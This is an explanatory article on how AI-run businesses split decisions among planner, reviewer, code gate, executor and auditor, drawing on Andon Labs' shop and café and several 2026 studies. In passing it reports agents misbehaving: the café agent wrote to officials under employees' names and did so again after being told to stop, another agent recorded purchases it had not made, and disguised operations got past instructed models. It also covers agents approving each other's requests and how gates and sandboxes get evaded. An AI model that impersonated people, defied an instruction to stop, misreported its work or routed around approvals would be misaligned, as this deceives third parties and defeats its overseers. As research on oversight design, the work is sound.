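# AI reviewers in AI-run companies: how approval, blocking and audit work

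## What an AI-run company is and how its work is divided

An AI-run company is a business in which software agents built on language models, rather than employees, make most of the everyday decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge, whom to hire and which supplier to use. A person or organisation, called the principal, is still responsible for the agents. Agents that can spend money and hire staff need some check on their decisions, and one option is to have another agent review them. An AI reviewer is a separate language-model agent that judges a proposed plan, an action or a result, and may have the power to block what it judges.

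A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The model writes a call to a tool, the surrounding software carries out the call, and the result can go back to the model as input for its next step (Weber 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). An agent is a language model with tools and a goal that takes actions over many such steps, though definitions vary. Weber's is broader and includes any component that answers a prompt, with or without tools, while other writers require planning or some control over the order of the steps.

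Companies differ widely in how much they leave to agents. At the low end, an agent drafts replies to customers or sorts incoming messages within a process that people designed in advance. Weber calls this an AI-enhanced workflow. It usually runs unattended, though sometimes a person checks intermediate results, either every time or only when the decision is critical or the system's confidence is low. A copilot works inside another program, and the user confirms each step. Products that vendors sell as agents go further. The AI plans a chain of steps, and the user sees only the outcome. At the high end, agents make all the daily decisions, and people supply the labour, the money and the legal standing. Very few businesses come close to this, and those that advertise it keep people involved in more of the work than they suggest.

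### The businesses that exist in late 2026

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies AI safety by having agents run real businesses, has gone furthest in public toward AI-run companies. Its aim is "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", according to its entry at the startup investor Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*). The company started with Project Vend, an experiment with a vending machine at the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes each operation as a team in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and sub-agents handle procurement, customer communications and logistics.

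The lead agent of the shop, Andon Market, is Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna then designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and handles outside business by email, phone and card. People do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

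The dismissal of a worker in August 2026 shows how far Luna is in charge of the shop. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* recounts that Luna first proposed a formal warning and then a dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company conceded that Luna "needed a nudge". Lichtenberg reports that two months before the dismissal, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson had told Fortune's editorial director, Kristin Stoller, that such businesses ran without a single human decision-maker, which may be true of candle orders but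 was not true of this dismissal.

A clerk at the shop described the division of labour differently, saying he felt almost as if he ran the place himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) excerpts the *IEEE Spectrum* article that quotes him, along with an SFGate reporter's complaint that people rubber-stamp whatever Luna decides. By September the $100,000 was down to about $60,000. Andon Labs still began offering Pion, the platform its businesses run on, to outsiders through a waitlist.

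The Stockholm café has a lead agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona handles nearly everything else, from hiring to inventory. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Andon Labs employs the staff here too, and it calls the café a test for finding the ways agents fail rather than a commercial venture. In November 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

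Skyfall AI instead buys businesses that already have customers. In July 2026 it offered up to $1 million for a small software or e-commerce firm. According to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, the AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with a target of doubling revenue in six months. On 9 November Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that Skyfall's system was running three businesses. One had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, and another was still 3% below its level at purchase. It is hard to know how much of either change to credit to the AI, since a new owner also brings money and attention. In its July announcement, Skyfall AI spoke of "the first fully autonomous company", but in its November release it said that a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical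 decisions.

Paperclip is open-source software that arranges agents in an organisation chart, with a chief-executive agent at the top and managers and workers below. Its user guide, *Approvals*, compares the user's position to a seat on the board. The first approvals a new user encounters cover hiring another agent, the chief-executive agent's strategy, and restarting work after a budget has run out. A hire request lists the proposed role, the AI system behind it, its monthly budget and the agent it would report to. The chief-executive agent cannot start any task until the user approves its strategy. The user can approve, reject or ask for revisions as many times as needed, and can pause or terminate any agent at any time. Those approvals do not include individual purchases or customer emails under an approved strategy, so by default the user controls direction and staffing while the agents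 handle daily operations.

### One order of stock

When the café's fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Suppose a café split such a purchase among several parties.

The planner is the agent that proposes what to do, but it cannot buy anything. When it notices the spoilage, it writes a proposal specifying the number of kilograms, the wholesaler and the price. The proposal goes to the reviewer, which checks it against the menu and past orders and returns a verdict of allow, block or escalate. To escalate is to pass the decision to a person or a higher authority before it takes effect. A competent reviewer would block this order for canned tomatoes, because nothing on the menu uses them. The reviewer can err by stopping an order that should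 have gone ahead, called a false block, or by letting a harmful one through, called a missed harm. The café also has to settle the reviewer's blocking rights, which are the classes of decision it has the authority to stop. For example, the reviewer might be allowed to block stock orders but not changes to the price of a sandwich.

Suppose the planner comes back with a smaller, more frequent order of fresh tomatoes, and the reviewer allows it. The order then goes to the gate, which is ordinary program code that enforces fixed rules before an action can run, without asking a model. It checks, for example, whether the wholesaler is on the list and whether the total is under the limit. (Skyfall's "policy engine" is presumably something of this kind.) The gate's great strength is that persuasive wording has no effect on it, but it can't catch problems its rules don't cover. It would have passed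 the canned tomatoes as long as the total was under the limit and the wholesaler was on the list.

The executor, which may be an agent or a plain program, places the order. It works in a sandbox, a set of limits on the files, networks and tools it can reach, so a program that can reach the wholesaler's website can't reach the payroll. Every step adds an entry to the ledger, the append-only record of proposals, verdicts, executions and overrides. Some months later, an auditor from outside the pipeline samples orders from the ledger and checks whether the controls worked, such as whether the reviewer received the orders it should have and whether anything reached the wholesaler without passing the gate.

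Parts of this are common practice. Weber describes a planner-executor architecture, in which workers report back and the planner revises its plan until the result is good enough. Weber also describes "guardrail agents", which check other agents' inputs and outputs against safety rules, access rights or compliance requirements and can block or modify actions. Weber treats them as an add-on, like logging, that a designer can attach to any architecture without altering it. This is technically correct but understates their authority, because an agent that can stop an order shares in the decision.

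### Why divide a decision at all

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. It comes from accounting, where businesses have long had different people authorise payments, hold the money and keep the books. A clerk who both holds the cash and keeps the books can steal and hide the theft in the accounts. When different people do these jobs, theft requires collusion, and someone else has a fair chance of noticing an honest mistake. David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that business computer systems should enforce the same rule. In their example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. They also noted that collusion between these people can defeat the rule.

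*Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), by the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, explains why whole organisations follow a similar pattern. It breaks a decision into four steps, and the agent roles fit them fairly well.

| Step | What happens in it | Who does it in an agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Someone generates a proposal for using resources or making contracts | Planner |
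| Ratification | Someone chooses which proposals go ahead | Reviewer, or the person to whom it escalates; the gate applies the fixed rules |
| Implementation | Someone carries out the ratified decision | Executor |
| Monitoring | Someone measures the decision-makers' performance and rewards them accordingly | Auditor, working from the ledger; the principal acts on the findings |

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that when the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations that survive give management and control to different people. In a large corporation, the executives propose and carry out decisions, while the board ratifies and monitors them on behalf of the shareholders, who take the gains and losses. The separation applies to each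 decision, so the same person may manage one and control another. Small firms are the exception. A shopkeeper who owns the shop can do all four steps, because the shopkeeper bears the loss from a bad order.

Paperclip's strategy approval follows this scheme almost exactly, with an agent as executive and the user as board. The steps were divided less cleanly in the dismissal at Andon Market, where people prompted the decision, Luna proposed it, and people then ratified and implemented it. Mona's tomatoes seem to have gone from idea to delivery without ratification by anyone outside the agent system.

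Fama and Jensen's main reason for the separation is self-interest, but their argument can also apply to agents, which draw no salary. It rests on two conditions: that the decider does not bear the cost, and that the decider's aims can differ from the owner's. The first holds more fully for an agent than for any hired manager, as Mona's 3,000 gloves cost Mona nothing. The second can hold without greed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster, and did it again under another colleague's name after being told to stop. Mona was pursuing its task, not private gain, by a means its principal had forbidden.

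The exception for small firms therefore does not apply when an AI agent runs the company. A shop owner who orders the stock needs no one else's approval. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, an agent running a shop of the same size does, whatever the company's legal form, because someone else always pays for the agent's decisions.

Their point about knowledge applies only in part to AI-run companies. They argue that in a complex organisation, the knowledge relevant to decisions is scattered among many people and hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let those who have it initiate and implement decisions. Agents can easily pass text to each other, but a model has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed this limit for Mona's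 habit of forgetting earlier orders. Other knowledge is never written down. Mona once ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. The baristas had to point this out, and a reviewer with the same files as Mona would not have known it either.

Rewards carry over least well from human companies to AI-run ones. Human monitoring works partly through pay, promotion and reputation, and Fama and Jensen expect outside directors to monitor well because they have reputations to protect. An AI planner has no bonus to lose. The principal can rewrite its instructions, withdraw a tool or replace the model, which may well improve the next decision. But the prospect of these changes probably doesn't deter an agent the way the prospect of dismissal deters an employee. An AI-run company therefore has to rely more on ratification, which happens before the money is spent.

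The bookkeepers' other reason, honest mistakes, may matter most in practice. Most of the trouble at Andon Labs' businesses looks like error: a lost attendance policy, eggs without a stove, and, in one trial with Fortune's journalists, an agent that recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. Whether or not the agents' interests conflict, catching such errors requires a checker whose mistakes differ from those of the agent it checks. Two agents built on the same model may not meet this condition, though two people usually do.

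## How a decision passes from plan to execution

Suppose an AI-run café decides to buy a $12,000 espresso machine from a supplier it has never used. The sum is large for a café, the supplier is unfamiliar, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the payment should go through every check the company has. The sequence in the table combines features of several published designs for controlling agents.

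| Step | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, by the planner | The café's goal, its records and the supplier's invoice | A form with fixed fields: payee, account number, amount, purpose, supporting documents |
| Gate | The form | A pass, a refusal or a referral to a person, with the rule that applied; on a pass or referral, a $12,000 hold on the budget |
| Review | The form, the documents and the plan behind them | A verdict of allow, block or escalate, with reasons |
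| Approval, by a person | The form and the reviewer's reasons | Permission for this exact payment, good for one use |
| Execution | The form and the permission | An instruction to the bank, with a reference number |
| Receipt | The bank's reply | A ledger entry that matches the payment to its approval; the hold becomes spending |

The planner fills in a form because program code can check a form but can do little with a sentence such as "settle up with the machine people". *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) limits structured proposals to a fixed list of operations with typed arguments, so the gate never has to interpret free text. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) uses a form that records the requester, operation, resource involved, purpose, context, supporting evidence and time.

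Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe the gate of AgentRunner, a system that carries out office tasks for chain businesses. Before AgentRunner calls any tool, the gate checks that every field has the right type, that the user behind the request has permission, and that the action stays within that user's brand and location. It then scores the risk and looks for an earlier copy of the action. A medium or high score halts everything until a person confirms. The café's gate would find that the form is valid, there is enough money and the payee is unknown. Its rule on unknown payees would send the payment to a person, whatever the reviewer later concludes. Such checks are quick; Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a policy check that runs before each tool call, including transfers of funds.

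In the tomato order, the gate ran after the reviewer. For a payment, it makes sense to run the gate twice, once before the reviewer and once just before execution. The first run avoids paying for a model to read a form with a missing account number. The second catches whatever has changed since the first, which can be a lot if the payment has waited two days for approval.

The reviewer reads the invoice, the quote and the planner's reason for replacing the old machine, none of which the gate can interpret. It might notice that the invoice includes a grinder nobody ordered. AgentRunner's reviewer, which Pan and Hou call the Critic, can approve, reject, escalate, ask the user a question or return the plan for revision, which suits a payment with one wrong field.

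Here the payment would need a person's approval as well as the reviewer's. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, classes an executed payment as an action that no later step can quietly reverse, and would have a person approve it first. Banks call this maker-checker, where one person enters a payment and another releases it. Blocking rights determine how small a payment must be for the café to skip this step.

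The executor then compares the form with the version the person approved, marks the approval as used and instructs the bank. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reference number that stays the same on every retry, and its ledger records an action as complete only when the receipt carries that number.

### Reviewing the plan, the action or the result

A company can put its reviewer at more than one point in this sequence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a research survey, distinguishes three kinds of check, each of which catches errors that the others miss: on the whole plan before anything happens, on each action just before it runs, and on the full record afterwards.

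A reviewer that sees the plan can ask whether the café needs the machine at all. If a repair would cost $600, the purchase is a mistake even if every field on the payment form is correct. Plan review is also the natural place to catch steps that look harmless individually but are harmful together. Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval for refunds above a threshold but could reach the same total through several smaller credits. A reviewer that sees only one credit at a time has no reason to object.

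Tallam considers this the most powerful point at which to intervene, but also the one where current agent software gives a reviewer the least to inspect, since many agents never write out a separate plan. The plan may also lack the most important details. For example, when the planner proposes replacing the machine, it may not yet have the supplier's account number. And an agent that meets an obstacle may change its plan after the review.

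An AI reviewer checking a single action, such as a payment, can catch a wrong digit in the account number, an amount that doesn't match the invoice, or a payment that appears nowhere in the approved plan. This review is also the last chance to stop the payment without having to undo it. The reviewer's view is narrow, but the company can widen it by providing the plan and the recent history along with the action.

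A review of the result comes too late to stop a payment, but it catches differences between what an agent reports and what happened. For example, the bank may have accepted the instruction but rejected it an hour later, or the invoice may still show as unpaid. Such differences are common. When Pan and Hou switched off the result checker in a trial on 537 tasks from a working business platform, 15.1% of the tasks that agents had marked complete were incomplete.

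A result reviewer also needs to be told what to compare the result with. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading agents, scores obedience to the plan separately from the quality of the outcome. A reviewer that checks only obedience would pass an unnecessary espresso machine if the plan called for one, and would mark down an agent that got the right result by ignoring its plan. Under the framework, the grader is also told to distrust an agent's statement that it has "verified" something and to find the tool call that would support it.

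*VReAct* (2026) assigns one checker to each level of the work, so that a rejection identifies the level that failed and the agent redoes only that level. For example, if a payment form had the wrong account number, the agent would redo the form without reconsidering the decision to buy. If a level reaches its limit on rejections, the system stops and reports where it got stuck instead of offering a worse answer.

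For the $12,000 payment, the café should review the plan, the action and the result. If it could do only one review, it should review the action, because a bad plan does no harm until an action carries it out, and reviewing the result can't bring the money back.

### What to check in code and what to leave to a model

Code suits any rule that the company can state in terms of fields and records, such as that no one has paid this invoice before or that the budget covers it. A model is useful for checks that require reading and judgment, such as whether the invoice describes the machine in the quote, whether $12,000 is a sensible price, and whether the planner's reason is sound. Some checks use both. For example, code can establish that a supplier is new, and a model can then consider whether its paperwork looks right.

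One reason to use code where it can do the job is consistency. Jing gave three commercial models the same cases five times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. The café's spending limit would be unreliable if the same purchase could be approved on one run and blocked on the next. The models also cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision, while the gate used no model.

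Uchibeke's results also favour fixed rules. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers talked the model into breaking its instructions 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. A comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive policy. The second result would be more informative with a rate of false blocks, since a policy that permits nothing would also stop every attack.

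Checks written in code also make errors, which tend to come from the records they consult. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker for computer commands on 9,930 commands and 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks on grammar and on whether the program exists caught half of all the errors. Every false alarm came from the check on command options, which relied on the tools' incomplete help texts. A café whose supplier list is six months old should expect similar false alarms. The 95.8% catch rate carries over poorly to payments, because a command is either valid or not, whereas a payment can be valid in every field and still go to a fraudster.

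It is hard to say how much each kind of check contributes. *VReAct* argues that existing systems mix structural checks with model judgement and report only the combined effect. Pan and Hou come closest to separating the two effects, by removing the model critic and leaving the gate in place, though their main measure has a flaw, discussed in the comparison below.

### Two agents and one budget

A budget limit is easy to get wrong in code, even though it looks like the simplest check. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of a system with $100,000 to spend. One agent proposes to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each can access only its own spending data, and each amount is under $100,000, so both go ahead and the system spends $105,000. Database researchers call this write skew, where two operations each follow a rule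 based on the data available to them but together break it.

The check has to cover the state that the agents share. Neither purchase is wrong on its own, so even a very capable reviewer attached to each agent would not catch the problem. In Sterling's design, agents can only submit proposed changes to a central "meta-agent", which reads the whole state and is the only component able to change it. Despite its name, the meta-agent decides by running a checklist in code. It records every acceptance and refusal, and for each refusal it also records the rule that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the rules then hold whatever the agents propose, including any rules that are badly written.

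A payment can exceed the budget even after a check of the total, because the total can change between the check and the payment. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, ran three agents at once on a shared budget of 60 units for calls to a paid model. Each agent checked the balance, made a call that cost 23 units and then recorded the spending. In all 30 trials, all three checked before any had recorded, so together they spent 69 units. When each agent instead had to reserve the money before spending it, and only one could reserve at a time, none of the 30 trials went over budget.

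Khan designed this test to produce the fault and used settings that made every trial nearly identical, so the 30 out of 30 result demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in business. However, Khan's catalogue of overruns from public software projects has 11 entries with the same pattern. Reserving can also block spending that the budget could cover. Khan's agents had to reserve a cautious 31 units for each call, so only one of the three could proceed, although the budget had room for two at the actual cost. The café can avoid this problem because it knows that the machine costs $12,000 and can reserve exactly that.

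The problem is worse with agents than with ordinary software because agents are slower. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, points out that an agent may take seconds or minutes to act on a fact after reading it, and another agent may change the fact in the meantime. Databases usually handle such conflicts by undoing one of the operations, which doesn't help once an email or a payment has gone out. Khan tested two remedies. The first, locking the shared data while an agent thinks, multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with one model and up to 2.3 with another. The second was to check before the final step whether anything relevant had changed and redo the work if it had, which added about 8% to the model's text usage on one workload.

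Human approval lengthens the time between the gate's first check and the payment from minutes to days. The gate should therefore reserve the $12,000 from when it first passes the form until the payment goes out or someone refuses it. Otherwise the café's other agents can spend the money while the owner is deciding.

### Designs with and without a model in the verdict

In VeriWeave Govern, models may draft policies and find or summarise documents, but code determines the final verdict by a fixed order of precedence. If any rule prohibits the action, the verdict is deny, however many other rules permit it. Otherwise, the action goes to a person if any rule requires review, if a required document is missing, or if no rule covers the action. It runs unattended only if none of these conditions applies. The code checks required documents by type, so ten weak documents can't replace a required signed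 quote.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave gave the right verdict 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. It wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the document requirement, and about 21% without the rule that prohibitions take precedence. The answer key encodes the same rules as the system, so these figures mostly show that the code does what its designers intended.

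In a smaller test, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had two people judge 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and the two agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched their judgments in 80% of the scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model, matched them in 97.3%. Neither system allowed anything the judges would have stopped. VeriWeave made 30 errors, each time referring an action to a person when the judges would have allowed it outright. The judges would have allowed 80 actions in total, so VeriWeave held up more than a third of the acceptable ones.

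Two widely used policy engines, given equivalent rules, made the same number and kind of errors, which suggests that overcautious rules caused the errors, not VeriWeave's machinery. The test shows how many unnecessary referrals a model's judgement could prevent. It doesn't show that a model would resist manipulation, because the researchers tested manipulation only on the synthetic cases, and they didn't run Gemma on those cases.

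In AgentRunner, a model has input into the decision. A Worker proposes an action, the Critic reviews it, the gate executes it and a Verifier checks the result. The amount of review depends on the risk. 54.7% of tasks, mostly simple queries, skipped the Critic, and only 14.9% went through all four roles. The system completed 88.9% of its 537 tasks successfully, at an average cost of $0.041, compared with $0.098 when every task went through all four roles.

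Pan and Hou's main result is that removing the Critic raised the rate of "risk execution errors" from 0.5% to 6.3%. But they define these errors as high-risk operations that ran without review, so removing a reviewer was bound to produce more of them. The fall in successful tasks, from 88.9% to 79.3%, is better evidence that the Critic was useful. The Critic also raised a false alarm 5% to 8% of the time. Another agent, the Orchestrator, dismissed about 70% of these false alarms because it decided that existing safeguards already covered the risk. This saves people's time, but it also means that one model can overrule another's objection without a person checking.

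In both designs, an action reaches the outside world only through code, which can stop it regardless of a model's output. When a case is doubtful but no prohibition covers it, VeriWeave sends it to a person, whereas AgentRunner has a model review it first. For the café, a sensible combination would let the reviewer block or escalate a payment that the gate has passed, but never release one that the gate has stopped. The model could then add caution but could not correct the gate's false blocks, which would need better rules.

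### Jing's test of separated roles

Jing's September 2026 study measures what separation of duties achieves when the proposer is an agent with real power over a computer. The design has four roles: a planner, a gate made of 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, an executor, and an auditor that reviews the ledger on a schedule. There is no AI reviewer. When the gate can't decide, the decision goes to a person, and no reply counts as a refusal.

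Jing first tried the simple alternative of instructing models to seek approval before any dangerous action. Three models from different companies received this instruction and then judged 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and 94.7% of the attempts to get a forbidden operation through in disguise succeeded.

Jing's headline results count a request for approval as though someone had granted it, on the reasoning that an agent working alone may approve its own requests. The 78.1% therefore includes models that stopped and asked as well as models that went ahead. It is a fair estimate of the danger in a company where nobody answers these requests, but the rate would be lower where a person does.

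The main test used 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns, such as a missing rule file. Jing ran eight variants of the system, from no controls to the full set. Five of the disguised operations could not have run on any system, so the attack rates cover the other 117.

| Variant | Successful attacks, out of 117 | Rate |
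|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check of the file just before it runs | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

Another variant accepted only structured proposals and let through 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 of the attacks could take that form. The remaining two variants were a partial version of the system and an older control. Jing warns against treating the control as an estimate of how real models behave.

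The complete system stopped 106 attacks that the uncontrolled one didn't. The simple gate accounts for 64 of these, the rest of the four-role structure for 15 and the sandbox for 27. The sandbox therefore provided about a quarter of the improvement, and it stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. Jing says it would be a mistake to credit the whole result to the separation of roles. For a payment, the closest equivalent to a sandbox is a limit that the bank enforces, such as a card with a low spending limit or an account that never holds more than the agents may spend.

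The complete system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. In all six cases, the gate allowed the task but the sandbox stopped it, because the sandbox's list of permitted locations was narrower than the gate's. A company could prevent many such false blocks by making the two lists match. Claude Opus 5, one of the three instructed models, failed to carry out only 1 of 30 ordinary tasks, but it let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks.

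Most of the sandbox results come from a simulation of the sandbox, but Jing reran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that properly tested it, 5 took effect, or 7.6%, close to the simulated 7.7%. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but they were five different attacks, so the similar totals may be luck. Stronger evidence comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran both with the real sandbox on and with it off. Of these, 45 succeeded only with it off, and none succeeded only with it on.

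The tests also exposed four programming faults that nobody had noticed when reviewing the design. One made the gate crash on certain proposals and treat each crash as a refusal, so the system looked stricter because part of it had failed. Another lost ledger entries when several processes wrote at once.

One author ran the whole study on one Windows computer, using file and system operations but no payments. The ranking of the controls probably applies to other kinds of work better than the rates do. The study leaves out collusion between agents, which matters for an AI-run company because the planner, the reviewer and the party answering a request for approval may all be agents. Jing quotes an industry analyst's warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

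### Why an approval covers exact content and works once

Two of the four faults Jing described concerned approvals. In the first version, the executor checked that the description of an action matched the approved one, but not that the file it was about to run was unchanged. In two of seven tests, a file that had been changed after approval ran and deleted a decoy Jing had planted to detect this. The fix was to compute a digest of the file, a short code that changes if any of the content changes, and compare it again just before execution. With this check, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering attempts, up from 61.3%.

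At the café, approval to pay the espresso supplier has to cover the specific payee, account number, amount, currency and invoice. If the planner later corrects the account number, the old approval no longer applies and the owner has to review the payment again.

The other fault let an agent reuse an old approval. The system blocked 77.8% of such attempts before Jing made approvals single-use, and all of them afterwards. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing permissions for agents, also makes permits single-use. Each permit matches one operation with its exact arguments, and an attempt uses it up even if the tool fails.

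That leaves a problem when nobody can tell whether the attempt failed. Xu and colleagues describe an agent with permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost, so the agent asks again. Because the first permit is spent, the system issues a new one, and $500 goes out a second time even though each permit worked only once, as designed.

Xu and colleagues ran agents through 10,152 tasks with uncertain outcomes of this kind. The agent proposed the same action again in 39.8% of all tasks and in 58.0% of those where a confirmation was lost. This can happen without an attacker, because trying again is a reasonable response to receiving no reply.

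The proposed remedy attaches the limit to the person's decision instead of the permit. The ledger keeps one lasting record for each approval, and every repeat request leads back to that record. If a payment has started and its outcome is unknown, the executor retries with the original reference number, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. In tests on 282 high-risk actions, neither of two versions of this design produced a duplicate.

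The guarantee depends on the software recognising when two differently worded requests are for the same payment. It also depends on someone labelling the tools correctly. When the researchers put read-only labels on tools that make changes, 97.1% of their security cases ended in an unsafe action. The bank also has to honour the reference number. If it doesn't, the ledger can show one approved payment of $12,000 while $24,000 leaves the account.

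## Which decisions an AI reviewer should be able to block

How readily a reviewer should block a decision depends on how much harm would result from wrongly approving it and from wrongly blocking it. The espresso machine purchase went through every check because the sum was large, the supplier was new and a bank transfer is hard to reverse. Putting a $40 customer refund through the same checks would cost the café more than it could save.

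### When blocking costs less than allowing

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and B the cost of a false block, such as the sales the café loses while a good purchase waits. Allowing the action costs pL on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)B on average, because a block is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

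p > B / (B + L)

For the supplier payment, suppose that L is the full $12,000, because a fraudster would keep all of it, and that a false block costs $300. The threshold is then 300/12,300, or 2.4%. For a $40 refund, a false block costs perhaps $10 in goodwill and extra messages, so the threshold is 10/50, or 20%.

The threshold for blocking the payment is low enough that the reviewer should block it even if it puts the chance of harm at only 3%. At that estimate, allowing the payment costs $360 on average and blocking it costs $291. But 97 of every 100 such blocks will be false, so a company that judged the reviewer by how often its blocks were right would conclude that it was far too strict.

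The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the bank could recover half the money, or if a false block cost $600 instead of $300, the threshold would roughly double, to 4.8%. So the café can use rough estimates, as long as they are good enough to tell whether a harmful payment would cost 40 times as much as a false block or only four times.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes it as a trade-off between leaving a sick patient untreated and treating someone who doesn't need it.

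### When to ask a person

Suppose that escalating a decision takes $15 of the owner's time and that the owner never makes a mistake. Escalation then costs $15 whatever the value of p. Allowing the payment costs more than $15 once p exceeds 15/12,000, or 0.125%, and blocking it costs more than $15 until p reaches 95%. The reviewer should therefore escalate almost every payment it has any doubt about.

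Owners can miss harmful payments. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught only 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands. If the owner catches harmful payments at the same rate and never blocks a good one, 86.4% of the harmful payments that the reviewer escalates still go out, and escalation costs $15 + 0.864pL. Escalation is then the least expensive option only when p is between about 0.9% and 2.7%. Allowing costs less below that range, and blocking costs less above it.

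| Decision and checker | Allow | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, perfect owner | p below 0.125% | 0.125% to 95% | above 95% |
| Payment, owner who catches 13.6% | p below 0.9% | 0.9% to 2.7% | above 2.7% |
| Refund, any owner | p below 20% | never | above 20% |

Escalating the refund never pays, because the owner's time costs $15 and the worst result of simply blocking it is a $10 mistake.

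Even within the narrow range, escalating to an inattentive owner saves little. At a 2.4% chance of harm, allowing and blocking both cost about $293. An owner who catches every harmful payment reduces that to $15, but one who catches 13.6% of them reduces it only to $268. If the owner caught fewer than about 5%, escalating this payment would never be the cheapest choice. An owner who sees one large payment a month probably does better than 13.6%, but the café would have to measure that.

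The $15 also has to include the cost of waiting. If the supplier's offer expires while the owner is on a flight, escalating the payment costs as much as wrongly blocking it, plus the owner's time.

Pauker and Kassirer faced the same problem with diagnostic tests, which can also be wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that they replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor rules out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one. A less accurate test brings the thresholds closer together, and so does a less careful owner.

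*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result for a junior agent that can consult a senior one. After finishing its work, the junior should consult the senior when its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the cost of asking, and L is the loss if the result is wrong. If the senior is no more reliable than the junior, asking is a waste however large the loss. A company should consider this before routing escalations to a second model instead of a person.

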